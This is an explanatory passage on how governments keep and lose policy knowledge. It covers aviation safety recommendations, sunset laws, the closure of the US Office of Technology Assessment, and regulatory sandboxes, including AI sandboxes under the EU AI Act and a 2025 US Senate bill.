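A government can forget what it has learned when staff leave or attention moves on. In aviation, the safety board partly remedies this by keeping a public list of its recommendations and following each one until it considers the matter closed. The Department of Transportation must also reply within 90 days to the recommendations it receives. The board says recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations, which is encouraging, although the figure may partly reflect that the board tends to recommend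 things agencies are willing to do.

Review clauses, which require legislators to revisit a law after a set period, have a mixed record. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, under which state agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Within about five years, 36 states had such laws, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas, which gave the job to a commission with its own staff, still reviews agencies regularly. An expiry date, like the one on Congress's 1998 ban on new internet taxes, gives legislators a chance to reconsider a law but doesn't ensure that they do so carefully.

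Technology assessment offices are meant to give legislators their own source of expertise. The US Office of Technology Assessment opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 studies. In 1983 it found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them for that purpose. The study probably helped bring about the ban, but unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for it.

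Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, a few months before it passed Section 230. It is unclear whether keeping the office would have changed that law, because legislators had often ignored its advice and nobody knows what it would have told them about online platforms. Its closure shows that an institution for preserving knowledge needs political support to survive. Several European parliaments kept similar offices, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expanded its own technology work in 2019.

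In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one for financial companies in 2016. The economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering it. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies, but it doesn't show whether the regulator learned anything or wrote better rules as a result. Companies choose whether to apply, so a regulator may learn most about those with the least to hide.

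The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The authority in charge must write an exit report on each project's activities, results and lessons, and must publish an annual report on the sandbox, or a summary of it. By contrast, the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Ted Cruz introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would mainly let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Regulators can learn from a waiver which rules are unnecessary, but only if somebody records what happened while those rules were waived.
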